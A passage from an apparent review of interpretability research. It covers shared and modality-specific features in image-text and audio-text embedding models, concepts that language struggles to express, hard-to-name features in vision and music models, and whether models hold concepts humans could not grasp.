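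The extra training term might make the SAE find shared features that aren't there, so the team tested it on artificial embeddings whose true features they knew. When concepts had the same direction in both kinds of input, the average similarity between the SAE's activations and the true ones was 0.29 for the ordinary SAE and 0.52 for the modified one. When the directions differed, the two did about equally well, at 0.83 and 0.81. So the extra term did not produce false shared features in this test, but its weight has to be chosen carefully. On CLIP embeddings, a weight below 0.0001 had almost no effect, and one above 0.001 always produced useless features that were active on every input.

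The team then trained both kinds of SAE on a million embeddings from each of six models, including two sizes each of CLIP and OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. In the modified SAEs, most features were active for both images and text, with moderate energy. A few single-modality features had very high energy. These pointed in nearly the same direction (the average cosine was above 0.9), never occurred together, and collectively covered nearly every input of their modality. They therefore act like a constant that marks an embedding as an image or a text, though some also responded to recognisable things, such as logos in images and news in text. Other image-only features responded to sports, famous people and badly cropped pictures, while other text-only features responded to traditional holidays and lists of names.

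The paper's measurements support somewhat weaker claims than its conclusions, which are that shared features account for all of the alignment between images and text, that single-modality features fully explain the modality gap, and that removing those features does no harm. To see which features account for the alignment, the team added up the bridge scores of all pairs that include a shared feature and divided by the total for pairs that include none. The ratio was 4.2 for the smaller CLIP model, 16.6 for the larger OpenCLIP model and 1.5 for SigLIP 2. Pairs of single-modality features therefore account for about 19%, 6% and 40% of the total bridge score, respectively.

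The effect of removing single-modality features also varies. The table shows how often the rebuilt embeddings picked out the right partner from a batch of 256 pairs. LAION is the web collection the SAEs were trained on.

| Model | LAION, all features | LAION, shared only | COCO, all features | COCO, shared only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, smaller | 88.2% | 76.0% | 53.4% | 43.0% |
| CLIP, larger | 90.9% | 89.1% | 56.6% | 53.6% |
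| OpenCLIP, smaller | 95.2% | 93.3% | 61.7% | 57.5% |
| OpenCLIP, larger | 96.4% | 96.4% | 67.8% | 63.3% |
| SigLIP | 90.7% | 90.1% | 63.6% | 58.1% |
| SigLIP 2 | 30.7% | 31.3% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

Removal barely lowers scores for most models on LAION, but it lowers them by three to ten points on COCO. The test also covers only what the SAE reconstructed. The smaller CLIP model matched 71% of COCO pairs with its original embeddings, so the SAE's reconstruction lowered its score more than the removal did.

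For the same CLIP model, removing single-modality features reduced the distance between the average image and text embeddings on LAION from 0.723 to 0.040. A measure that compares the full sets of embeddings fell less, from 0.679 to 0.355, though any two finite samples would show some difference on this measure. Subtracting each set's average from its embeddings instead left the measure at 0.686, so the single-modality features account for more of the separation than a constant shift does.

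The shared features are also useful for editing image embeddings. Adding the text embedding of "is not red but blue" to the image embedding of a ruby should give something close to the image embedding of a sapphire. In tests on pictures of clothing with SigLIP 2, a simple classifier distinguished such sums from real image embeddings 99% of the time. Adding only the text's shared features reduced this to 61%, and the edited embeddings retrieved the right pictures slightly more often.

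### Why the two decompositions disagree

Both teams studied CLIP and SigLIP, yet one found almost no shared concepts among the most active features and the other found mostly shared ones. An invented example shows how both can be right. Suppose photographs of dogs have the embedding (0.87, 0.5) and captions about dogs have (0.87, −0.5), which is 60 degrees away. Two lists of features rebuild these embeddings exactly:

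| | Features | Needed for a dog photograph | Needed for a dog caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5) | The first | The second |
| Shared | "dog" (1, 0), "image" (0, 1) and "text" (0, −1) | "dog" and "image" | "dog" and "text" |

If dog images and dog text have separate features, images and text have no concept in common, although the bridge score would connect the two dog features. With the shared list, "dog" is common to both, and removing the "image" and "text" features closes the gap between image and text embeddings. The embeddings are equally consistent with both lists. The separate list needs fewer active features per input, but the shared list becomes the shorter one as concepts are added, because each new concept needs one feature instead of two.

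Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) show in *Same Concept, Different Directions* that real embeddings have an angle between the image and text directions for the same concept. They trained one SAE on images and another on texts, then found the feature in each that best identified each of 65 COCO object categories. The average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the image and text directions for the same category was 0.511, which corresponds to an angle of about 61 degrees. Differences between training runs can't explain all of this distance, because matched image and text features were farther apart than matched features from two SAEs trained on the same kind of input.

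The paper also proves when a reward for common activations merges two such directions. Let ρ be the cosine between them and λ the weight of the reward. With enough features available, the SAE keeps two separate features if λ is below

$$\lambda^*=\frac{2(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}$$

and replaces them with a single one halfway between if λ is above it. The merged feature then fails to rebuild a share (1 − ρ)/2 of the concept's squared strength. For directions 60 degrees apart, ρ is 0.5, so λ* is about 0.67 and the merged feature loses a quarter.

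This proof considers one concept and an SAE that can use only one feature at a time, so the SAE can't combine "dog" with "image", which is how the shared list avoids the loss. In experiments by Dhimoïla and colleagues, the reward lowered the fraction of variance explained for CLIP only slightly, from 0.859 to 0.837. Lee and colleagues also assume that an image and its caption contain exactly the same concepts at the same strengths, which rules out bad cropping. Part of the 61 degrees may therefore reflect a difference in content. A "dog" direction learned from photographs could partly represent grass, which dogs often stand on but captions rarely mention.

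The definition of "shared" also differs. Dhimoïla and colleagues count a feature as shared if images contribute between 5% and 95% of its energy. A feature that is active equally often for images and words but four times as strongly for images gets 94% of its energy from images, so it still counts as shared. They report that the exact cutoff matters little, because most scores lie close to 0, 0.5 or 1.

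The type and size of the SAE seem to matter more. Dhimoïla and colleagues also tested an ordinary SAE of the type that Papadimitriou and colleagues used. With eight times as many features as CLIP has dimensions and about 20 active at once, its ratio of shared to single-modality alignment was 0.97, compared with 4.23 for the modified SAE. With 64 times as many features as dimensions and about 50 active, the ratio was 2.71 for the ordinary SAE and 2.69 for the modified one. At the larger size, the ordinary SAE thus showed about as much shared structure as the one trained to find it. In both papers, the proportion of concepts that appear common to images and text therefore depends on the SAE as well as on CLIP.

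Lee and colleagues compared the approaches by how often the lists of activations alone identified the right COCO caption for a photograph. An ordinary SAE shared by images and captions ranked the right caption first for 6.1% of photographs. Adding the reward for common activations gave 4.7%, though this varied considerably between runs. Two separate SAEs reached 16.0% after the team paired features from the two by how strongly they were active together on matching images and captions. Learning separate directions and matching them later therefore looks like the better starting point for finding counterparts. But the procedure gives every active image feature a partner, even a feature for bad cropping, so the strength of a match matters more than its existence.

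The situation may differ in vision-language models that write answers, because image patches and words pass through the same layers. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained one SAE on image and text activations from such a model, Qwen2.5-VL. Some features were active for both images and text. They also scored how similar each feature's strongest inputs were to one another, and in one middle layer this score averaged 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text. If the two scores are comparable, a feature may have a clear meaning in text but a muddled one in images, so a feature that is active for both doesn't necessarily represent the same thing in both.

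### What sounds and captions have in common

Zhu and colleagues avoid the choices that an SAE involves by looking directly for directions along which sounds and captions vary together. Their method, COMET, starts with the embeddings of matching captions and recordings from a CLAP model and subtracts the average of each kind. The captions form the rows of a matrix *T* and the recordings the rows of a matrix *A*. A standard technique called singular value decomposition then splits the product of the two:

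$$T^{\top}A=U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

Each column of *U* is a direction in text embeddings, and the same column of *V* is the matching direction in audio embeddings. The diagonal matrix Σ gives the strength of each pair, and the pairs are sorted by strength. A pair is strong when the captions and recordings both vary a lot along their directions and vary together.

Here is an invented example with four recordings, whose embeddings have two numbers each:

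| Recording | Audio: dog or rain | Audio: echo | Caption: dog or rain | Caption: long or short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in a hall | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog in a field | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Rain in a hall | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Rain in a field | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Multiplying the columns gives

$$T^{\top}A=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The source of the sound forms a shared pair with strength 4. Echo varies just as much between the recordings, but its strength is 0 because nothing in the captions varies with it.

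Zhu and colleagues applied the method to 19,195 pairs of recordings and captions, using a CLAP model with 1,024 dimensions. About 100 pairs of text and audio directions contained nearly all the shared variation. For some of these pairs, the captions with the highest values described traffic with birdsong, speech, machinery, falling coins and sirens. When only each text direction's effect on its paired audio direction is counted, the first 100 pairs contributed 0.1931 of the 0.1937 average similarity between matching recordings and captions. The correlation between text and audio values dropped to about 0.23 by the hundredth pair and then declined slowly to zero, so there is no sharp boundary after the first 100.

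The other 924 directions in each kind of embedding are largely specific to sound or to text. The part of an embedding in these directions had an average length of 0.344 for text and 0.301 for audio, compared with 0.770 and 0.776 for the shared part. In terms of squared length, these directions therefore account for about 17% of the variation in text embeddings and 13% in audio embeddings.

### Whether the remainder is noise or content

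Retrieval works almost as well with only the 100 shared directions as with the full embeddings. In one collection, the right recording came first for 17.3% of captions, compared with 17.4% for the full embeddings, and its average rank improved from 42 to 36. In a second collection, the right caption came first for 36.9% of recordings, down from 40.7%, so the rest of the embedding may also hold a little shared information.

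The remainder is also almost useless for writing captions. CIDEr measures how closely generated captions match human ones. A captioning model's CIDEr score was 41.1 with the full audio embeddings, 42.0 with the shared part, 7.5 with the remainder and 5.4 with no information about the recording. Zhu and colleagues say that the remainder "could contain modality-specific content or noise", and elsewhere they simply call it noisy.

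Neither test distinguishes the two, because both measure only what captions express. In the example with four recordings, echo is a real property of the sound, and the audio embedding records it perfectly. But someone who kept only the echo could not retrieve the right caption or write a better one, since no caption mentions it. The same objection applies to the image features that Dhimoïla and colleagues removed, because a model can lose all information about bad cropping and still match pictures with captions that never mention it.

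A trained encoder normally gives the same embedding each time it processes the same recording, so "noise" here must mean variation that doesn't follow any stable property of the sound. A better test would use the remainder alone to predict properties that captions omit but that software can measure or a database records, such as echo, microphone type or the speaker's identity. Another would check whether two excerpts from the same recording have more similar remainders than excerpts from different recordings with the same caption. Success on either test would show that the remainder isn't only noise. If one property can't be predicted, there are still many others to test.

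People can see what the badly cropped pictures have in common, so at least one image-only feature tracks a real property. But Dhimoïla and colleagues present such features as a gallery of examples, and some of the strongest single-modality features there have no obvious meaning.

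## Concepts for which people have no word

English has no single word for what badly cropped photographs share, but the phrase "bad cropping" describes it well enough. Other properties are harder to describe. People may recognise a property when they see or hear it and still be unable to put it into words, or they may be unable to recognise it at all without instruments. Colours, sounds, smells and pixel patterns can all pose any of these difficulties:

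| | A phrase will do | People recognise it but can't describe it | People need instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shade of colour | The blue of shallow sea over sand | One paint chip among dozens of similar greens | The difference between a pure yellow light and a mix of red and green light that looks the same |
| Smell or timbre | Burnt rubber, or a voice on a telephone | What distinguishes two friends' voices | An odourless gas, or overtones too high to hear |
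| Pattern in pixels | A checkerboard of light and dark pixels | The look of pictures from one old camera | A tiny shift in brightness, spread over thousands of pixels |

Two tests distinguish these situations. In the first, one person describes the property and another uses only the description to pick out examples. In the second, people study some examples and then sort new ones. If people pass the first test, a phrase can stand in for the missing word. If they pass only the second, they can recognise the property but can't put it into words. If they fail both even after practice, they probably need instruments to detect it.

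A model's feature can also lack a name for reasons unrelated to language. The people or software naming it may have made too little effort. Or the feature may be a mixture of unrelated properties that is best described with a list, like the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

### What different languages can express

Levinson and Majid (2014), in *Differential Ineffability and the Senses*, distinguish weak ineffability, where a particular language can't express something, from strong ineffability, where no language can. By their strict test, a language can express a property only if it has an expression that is true exactly when the property is present. Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, has no such expression for blue. A speaker can say something looks like the shallow sea over sand, but the listener has to guess how shallow, and may think the speaker means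 the texture.

Blue is therefore only weakly ineffable, since English has a word for it. Languages have between two and fifteen basic colour terms.

English is much poorer in words for smells. "Stinky" and "fragrant" mostly express dislike or liking, and "smells like a rose" names a source. To find out whether this is true of languages in general, Majid, Roberts and colleagues (2018), in *The differential coding of perception in the world's languages*, asked 313 speakers and signers of 20 languages to name colours, shapes, sounds, textures, tastes and smells. For each item, they measured agreement within a language as

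$$D=\frac{\sum_i n_i(n_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

where *N* is the number of descriptions and *nᵢ* is how many people gave description *i*. If six of ten people say "smoke" and the other four each say something different, *D* is 30/90, or 0.33. It is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if no two people do.

The 20 languages produced 13 different rankings of the senses. Agreement on smells was low almost everywhere, but speakers of Umpila, an Australian language, agreed more about smells than about anything else. They were the only hunter-gatherers in the sample, and their average agreement on smells was 0.31, compared with 0.10 for the other communities. Earlier work cited by Majid and colleagues found that the Jahai, hunter-gatherers on the Malay Peninsula, name smells as easily as colours. A fixed limit of the human nose or brain therefore can't explain why English has so few smell words.

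The sounds in the experiment varied in pitch, loudness and tempo, so the results provide little evidence about timbre, the quality that distinguishes a violin from a flute playing the same note. Communities with specialist musicians agreed more about the sounds (0.27 compared with 0.11), which suggests that practice helps.

People can agree closely on a word that leaves out some of what they perceive. The researchers reduced "light moss green" to "green" before counting, so speakers could agree perfectly on a colour chip without telling a listener enough to find it among the other greens. The measure shows whether a community has a common category, but not how finely that category divides what people see.

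Faces are a better candidate for strong ineffability. Most people can recognise their grandmother but can't describe her well enough for a stranger to find her at a station. Levinson and Majid note that police forces would have developed a vocabulary for this if it were easy. They consider two kinds of explanation. The brain's system for recognising faces may pass on only the result, such as a name, and not the details it used. Or the details may be available but hard to put into words, because words are poor at expressing exact proportions. No language is likely to have a word for "a nose that makes an angle of 135 degrees with the forehead".

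If the second explanation is right, some features of image models should be hard to name for the same reason. For example, a feature could respond to a precise ratio of distances, which would be easy to measure but tedious to describe in words.

### Shades finer than a person's concepts

Philosophers have used shades of colour to argue that people perceive more than their concepts cover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) traces the argument to Gareth Evans, who doubted in 1982 that people have as many colour concepts as shades they can tell apart. It can be set out in four steps:

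1. A person can see that two very similar reds, red27 and red29, are different, so the experiences of the two shades have different contents.
2. The person has no separate concepts for them and thinks of both simply as red.
3. If the person's concepts made up the whole content of these experiences, the two contents would be the same.
4. Therefore, the content of experience is not wholly conceptual.

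John McDowell rejects the second premise. While looking at a colour chip, a person can think "that shade". This concept is as fine-grained as the experience because the chip determines which shade the concept refers to. McDowell adds that the person must still be able to think of the shade after the chip is out of view, if only briefly. For example, someone might remember the colour of a rose they can no longer see and want to paint a room that shade.

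Kelly (2001), in *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience*, uses this requirement against McDowell. Suppose a person can always tell two similar greens apart when they are side by side. An examiner then shows the person one of them ten times, each time asking whether it is the shade that was on the left, and the person says yes five times and no five times. The person's experiences of the two greens differed, but the person can't re-identify the shade, so by McDowell's standard the person lacks the concept "that shade". Something like this happens to people who choose between two paint chips, drop them, and can't remember which they preferred.

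McDowell could drop the re-identification requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Bill Brewer, who had defended a similar view, later revised it, and that Philippe Chuard argues that having such a concept doesn't require re-identification. Kelly defends the requirement with another example, of someone who can tell a triangle from a square but recognises the same triangle only half the time. It seems wrong to say that this person knows what "that shape" is.

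Another reply is that the person has a single experience of the difference between the greens, rather than a separate experience of each shade. Kelly admits to having no decisive answer, but suspects that people could also tell two such differences apart without being able to re-identify them.

Richard Heck raises a further objection, which applies even if re-identification isn't required. A person has to see a shade before pointing to it in thought, so the pointing can't be what gives the experience its content. Brewer replies that seeing the shade and having the concept are the same event, so neither comes first. Settegast (2023), in *Fineness of grain and the hylomorphism of experience*, instead defends McDowell by arguing that thought and experience have the same kind of content but present it differently, thought through language and experience through the senses.

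Kelly's objection is strong against McDowell's original position if people remember shades less precisely than they can tell them apart. The evidence seems to support this, but it is a contingent fact about human memory. Without the memory requirement, "that shade" still counts as a concept, but only while the sample is in view. In either version, a listener who can't see the sample gets no idea of the colour from the phrase.

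The argument also affects how to test whether people recognise what a feature detects. Someone who sees ten of the feature's top-activating examples on one screen may notice what they share but fail to recognise it in a new picture an hour later. Having people sort new pictures after a delay would show whether they can re-identify the shared property, while asking them whether the ten pictures look alike would not.

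### Image features that are hard to name

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examines SAE features from almost every layer of CLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained to classify images. The researchers described about 6,600 features by hand, 200 per layer, and checked one another's descriptions. In a separate test, they rated 640 displays per layer without knowing whether each showed an SAE feature or a single neuron. They gave a display 1 if they could interpret it, 0.5 if they were unsure and 0 if they couldn't. Sixteen people from outside the field also rated displays.

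Both groups found SAE features easier to interpret than neurons. Features in the early and late layers were generally easier than those in the middle. English has words for both of the paper's examples of difficult middle-layer concepts. One is the subtle space between two objects, and the other is vanishing points, the standard drawing term for where parallel lines such as railway tracks seem to meet. In these cases the difficulty was noticing what the pictures had in common, which took considerable effort.

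A feature can seem to have no describable meaning because of how it is displayed. Many features in the early layers are active in only a few patches of a picture, sometimes just one. They looked uninterpretable when people saw only whole pictures, but became clear once people also saw the patches that activated them most.

One first-layer feature responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fits the model's patch grid. If the same corner falls across several patches, the feature stays inactive. "L-shaped corner" is therefore too broad a description, and "L-shaped corner aligned with the patch grid" is about right. This phrase is easy to understand, but the grid is invisible in a photograph, so people need software to draw it before they can apply the phrase.

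For some features, the pictures show a clear pattern that the researchers could not describe concisely, so people seem to recognise something they can't put into words. Measurement can help describe such features. For curve detectors, the researchers made artificial pictures of curves at different angles and plotted each feature's response against the angle, which is more precise than a label like "upper half of a curve".

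The researchers also had separate categories for features that respond to several distinct groups of pictures and for features with no visible pattern. Features in the first category are mixtures. Those in the second are harder to explain, since they could be mixtures with too many parts to notice, represent properties that people can't see, or have needed a better display. The ratings alone aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

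### Objects a model never heard named

A concept can also have a word that is missing from the text a particular model was trained on. In *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025) studied CVCL, a small model trained like CLIP, but on recordings from a camera worn by one child between 6 and 25 months old. The data consisted of about 600,000 video frames and 37,500 remarks addressed to the child.

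CLIP-Dissect, used with a list of 30,427 words, identified neurons in CVCL that seemed to stand for objects never mentioned in the recorded speech in its training data, such as a rug. In each test of these neurons, the model was given one picture of the object and three of other things, and the picture that activated the neuron most was taken as the answer. The answer was right 76.8% of the time for objects the speech never named and 79.5% for objects it did, compared with 25% for guessing. An encoder trained on the same video without any text did about as well, at 78.0% and 77.5% respectively.

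Learning these distinctions evidently didn't require the captions. But every label came from a list of English words, so the experiment can't reveal a concept that English lacks. It concerns words that were missing from the model's training text but included in a larger vocabulary.

The labels also call for some caution, because the method found neurons for about 28% of the object classes even in a version of CVCL with random weights, compared with slightly less than half in CVCL itself. The picture test covered only classes for which the method had found a neuron, and the team chose those neurons using pictures from the same collection. The accuracy may therefore somewhat overestimate how well the neurons would work on entirely new pictures.

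### Sounds that resist description

Audio features are often harder to examine than image features because people can't take in ten recordings at a glance. *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (Singh, Cherep and Maes, 2025) trained SAEs on MusicGen, a model that generates music. One SAE could have 65,536 features. Even if only 1% were active, listening to ten ten-second clips for each would take about 18 hours, not counting time to think about what each feature represents.

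They therefore had an audio-language model suggest a label for each feature from the ten clips that activated it most strongly, and added suggestions from music classifiers. They then used CLAP to measure how well the suggestions fitted the clips. Before labelling, they discarded features that were active in fewer than 1% or more than 25% of recordings, partly because very common features seemed likely to have several meanings.

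Singh and colleagues report familiar concepts such as genres and instruments, but also coherent patterns with no clear counterpart in music theory or language. If listeners can recognise these patterns in new recordings, the patterns are among the properties that people hear but can't describe. A weak label from the software wouldn't show that people can't describe a pattern, because the language model and CLAP both learned from text and may fail to label a sound that people could describe with more effort. Filtering features by how often they activate doesn't rule out mixtures either, since a feature could respond to two unrelated sounds that are both fairly rare.

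Another study of music models, *From Isolated Feature to Orbits*, found a pattern that turned out to have a good description. It trained three SAEs on the same music at different pitches and used the relationships between them to arrange features in rings of 12, one for each semitone. In one ring, the active feature depended on the key. In a piece in B♭ major, one feature responded only to chords built on E♭, the fourth note of the scale.

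Someone who heard only that feature's strongest clips might call it "E♭ chord", but the whole ring suggests "the chord built on the fourth note of the major key", which musicians call the subdominant. In minor keys, the ring tends to follow the major key that uses the same notes. For a piece in A minor, which shares its notes with C major, the chord would be F, the fourth of C, rather than D, the fourth of A.

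There is no single common word for this pattern, but a phrase of about a dozen words describes it. Finding the phrase required comparing across keys, because listening to one feature's strongest clips would not have revealed it. The description is based on a few pieces in which the researchers examined the ring closely and on further samples in other keys, so there may be exceptions.

Timbre is likely to remain difficult to describe. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* notes that audio models compress sound in a way that obscures its meaning, and that automatic descriptions of their features are still limited. The paper measures timbre, which may allow researchers to identify a sound without having a word for it.

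### Properties that doctors had overlooked

Some image models make accurate predictions from properties that experts didn't know were there. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, trained a network on photographs of the back of the eye. Given one such photograph from a man and one from a woman, it could tell which was which 97% of the time (an AUC of 0.97). Eye doctors knew of no way to do this.

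In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues later looked for visible differences between male and female eyes. They trained their own network to predict sex, studied maps of the regions it used, and wrote down 14 possible differences. Nine held up in one new set of photographs, and five of those held up in another. In male eyes, the blood vessels were longer, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, was also darker.

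The team then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who had been no better than chance at telling male from female eyes and did much better after the training. So doctors could see at least part of what the network detected once someone told them where to look, without new words or special instruments. The network's prediction probably combines many such differences, each too weak to be reliable alone, and some may still be unknown.

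Predicting race from X-rays has proved harder to explain. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' recorded race, which was generally self-reported. On X-rays, the AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, although radiologists know of no way to do this by eye. Obvious substitutes did not explain the result, since body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55 and diagnoses gave 0.61. The networks could still predict race after the team removed much of the fine or coarse detail from the images.

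Lotter (2024) found part of the explanation in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays and mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias*. Technical choices, such as contrast settings and how much of the body the image includes, affected the networks' predictions. These choices differed somewhat between racial groups in the datasets Lotter studied, so the networks were partly detecting how hospitals took and processed the images.

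All of these settings have names. The unexplained part may be a mixture of further technical and physical differences, and there is no reason to expect a single property behind it, because recorded race is a social category. A prediction also combines many features, so failing to explain it doesn't show that any one of them lacks a name.

### Patterns in pixels that people can't see

The clearest examples of patterns that need instruments to detect are those spread thinly over a whole picture. Suppose a small picture consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. In pictures of cats, each number is on average 0.01 higher or lower than usual, following a fixed pattern, and in pictures of dogs the pattern is reversed. The numbers also vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. Guessing the animal from a single number is right only about 52% of the time. But if a program multiplies each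 number's deviation from its usual value by +1 or −1 according to the pattern and adds up the results, the average total is 30.7 for cats and −30.7 for dogs, with a standard deviation of about 11. The sign of the total identifies the animal correctly more than 99% of the time, even though the difference is far too faint to see.

Changing each number by only 0.02 would turn the average cat pattern into the average dog pattern. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) study patterns of this kind in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. For two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, they call a feature *f* useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst small change δ to the picture *x*:

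$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

The cat and dog pattern meets the first condition but not the second if δ can change each number by 0.02.

To find out whether real pictures contain such patterns, the researchers took small photographs in ten classes and changed each one very slightly so that a trained network would assign it to a different class. They then labeled each picture with that new class, so a picture that looked like a cat to people might be labeled "dog". When the researchers chose the new labels at random, a new network trained only on these pictures correctly classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs.

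In a stricter version, all images in a class received the same wrong label, so a network relying on the visible content would consistently answer wrongly. The new network still got 43.7% right, compared with 10% for guessing. The faint changes must therefore have included patterns that also occur in real photographs of the new class.

Later work has identified some properties of these patterns. In *High-Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) separated pictures into coarse shapes and very fine detail. For some pictures, the network recognised the object from the fine detail, which looked like almost nothing to a person, but failed on the coarse version, which looked normal. "Fine detail" therefore partly describes these patterns, but the term covers countless patterns and doesn't identify which one a network uses.

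In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues found that the patterns were useful for networks trained on class labels but much less useful for image models trained in other ways, including contrastive training. Some of the patterns may therefore depend as much on how a network learns as on what the pictures show.

People's inability to see the invented pattern is a bigger problem than the lack of a word for it. Naming it "cat shift" would not enable anyone to see it, though the list of pluses and minuses describes it exactly and lets a program detect it. Many real patterns are probably mixtures of such weak signals, with no simpler rule behind them. People can still understand how the sum works, so a pattern they cannot see is not necessarily an alien concept, meaning one they could not grasp even with explanation and effort.

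## Whether models hold concepts that humans could not grasp

An explanation can make up for people's inability to see faint pixel patterns, but a model might also use distinctions that no explanation could get across. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call a concept alien if it affects what the model computes and people could not understand it even with effort, translation or good explanations. They distinguish alien concepts from machine concepts that people may lack but could acquire with such help.

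Ayonrinde and Jaburi also state a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the conjecture is that humans, given enough time, concise explanations and memory aids, can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class". The weak form is that they can understand most of what is important. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no arguments for the conjecture. They also leave the complexity class undefined, so the strong form can't yet be tested, because its defenders could place any counterexample outside the class.

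In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) use a similar term, "xeno-representation", for a distinction that a model represents and uses but for which people have no adequate concept. They write about language models but say the problem applies to learned neural representations in general. All their examples are hypothetical. In one, a feature is active for a deceptive promise, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a picture whose most striking object turns out to be part of the background. "Violated expectation" roughly covers these cases, but the feature might track something more specific.

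A xeno-representation can be a concept that humans understand. One of the paper's examples is a feature that makes distant words share a letter, which, according to the paper, "can still be completely described in human terms". In one real case, people could not tell male retinas from female ones, and then partly learned to.

### Finding a representation without knowing what it means

Pierucci and colleagues separate designation, which specifies the representation under study, from interpretation, which explains in human concepts what it stands for. Suppose a feature of an audio model is active on the same recordings every time, and strengthening it makes the model more likely to answer "indoors". Researchers can locate this feature, measure it and predict its effects without knowing what the recordings have in common.

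A candidate xeno-representation has to meet three conditions: researchers can find it repeatedly across a defined set of contexts, changing it has a reproducible effect, and attempts to describe it give weak or unstable results while the feature itself stays stable. The paper recommends comparing the effect with the effects of changing random directions and confirming it on new data, since a search through many features will turn up some striking effects by chance.

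The third condition is the weakest evidence, because labels can also be unstable when the captioning model is poor, the word list is too short, or the feature mixes unrelated properties. A feature that meets all three conditions may still just be one that nobody has explained yet. To show that humans could not grasp it, researchers would need a reason to think that better explanations would fail too.

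The answer also depends on what "grasp" means. If it means following a calculation step by step with a computer's help, people can grasp anything a digital model computes, because the computation is a long series of simple operations. But people cannot grasp the faint pixel patterns if grasping a concept means recognising new examples unaided. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a standard between these two, allowing people to use tools but wanting explanations concise enough to provide understanding.

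### More distinctions than descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues give a mathematical argument that most possible distinctions have no description:

1. A model's internal state is a list of numbers. If each number can take any value on a continuous scale, there are infinitely many states.
2. A property corresponds to a set of states, such as all those in which the third number is above 0.5. Any set of states counts, however arbitrary.
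3. A description is a finite string of symbols. We can put all such strings in one numbered list, with the shortest first and those of equal length in alphabetical order.
4. Each description picks out at most one property, so the properties that have descriptions also fit in a numbered list.
5. By Cantor's theorem, no numbered list can include every set of states when there are infinitely many states.
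6. Some properties therefore have no description. In fact, the ones that do are a vanishingly small part of the total.

Step 5 holds because we can pair each property on the list with a different state, then define a new property that includes each of these states exactly when the paired property leaves it out. The new property therefore differs from every property on the list. Our definition of it uses a richer language than the original, but any richer language would miss other properties.

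The mathematics is sound, but real models don't have infinitely many states. A representation of 512 numbers stored in 16 bits each has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, which is enormous but finite. Every property can therefore be described, in principle, by listing the states it includes. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this and say the problem for real networks becomes the length of the description.

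Even for a set of only 100 images, there are far more possible features than short phrases to name them. A feature could be active on any subset of the images, which gives 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, ways to split them into active and inactive. A list of 10,000 words gives only 10²⁰ five-word phrases. Even if every phrase made sense and named a different split, only about one split in 13 billion would have a five-word name.

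| Images | Possible splits | Words needed to give every split its own phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 8 |
| 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ | 76 |
| 1.28 million (ImageNet's training pictures) | about 10³⁸⁵,³¹⁸ | about 96,000 |

The last row would require names the length of a novel. Even the eight-word names would mostly be arbitrary codes, like catalogue numbers, that don't describe the pictures.

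Training, however, favours distinctions that also work on new pictures. A feature that is active on an arbitrary half of 100 pictures doesn't help with the next one. Distinctions that do help must follow some regularity that is shorter to state than a full list of the pictures. The argument therefore shows that models could have distinctions without short names, but not that they do. Pierucci and colleagues agree that it is an empirical question which distinctions a trained model uses.

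The argument is also about designations rather than interpretations. "The states in which feature 4,211 is above 0.5" is a short, exact description for anyone who has the model's file. Because that file is finite, every distinction the model computes has a finite description of this kind. Some distinctions may still have no interpretation, but counting descriptions can't establish that. More seriously, a distinction could be simple for the network to compute but require an extremely long explanation in English.

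### Looking only for familiar concepts

Pierucci and colleagues also ask why researchers keep finding familiar concepts if so many other representations are possible. They call this a Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about why nobody has seen extraterrestrials. They answer that the methods mostly look for what people already know. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's representation, needs examples people have labeled. Network Dissection can assign only concepts from its list. Sparse autoencoders find features without labels, but researchers often judge the results by whether they can name the features.

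Some of the naming methods do have this bias, but they also leave many features without a good description, including about a third of the active features that Ferrando and colleagues tested in Gemma 3. Some of these could be xeno-representations, though mixtures and poor descriptions are more likely explanations for most of them.

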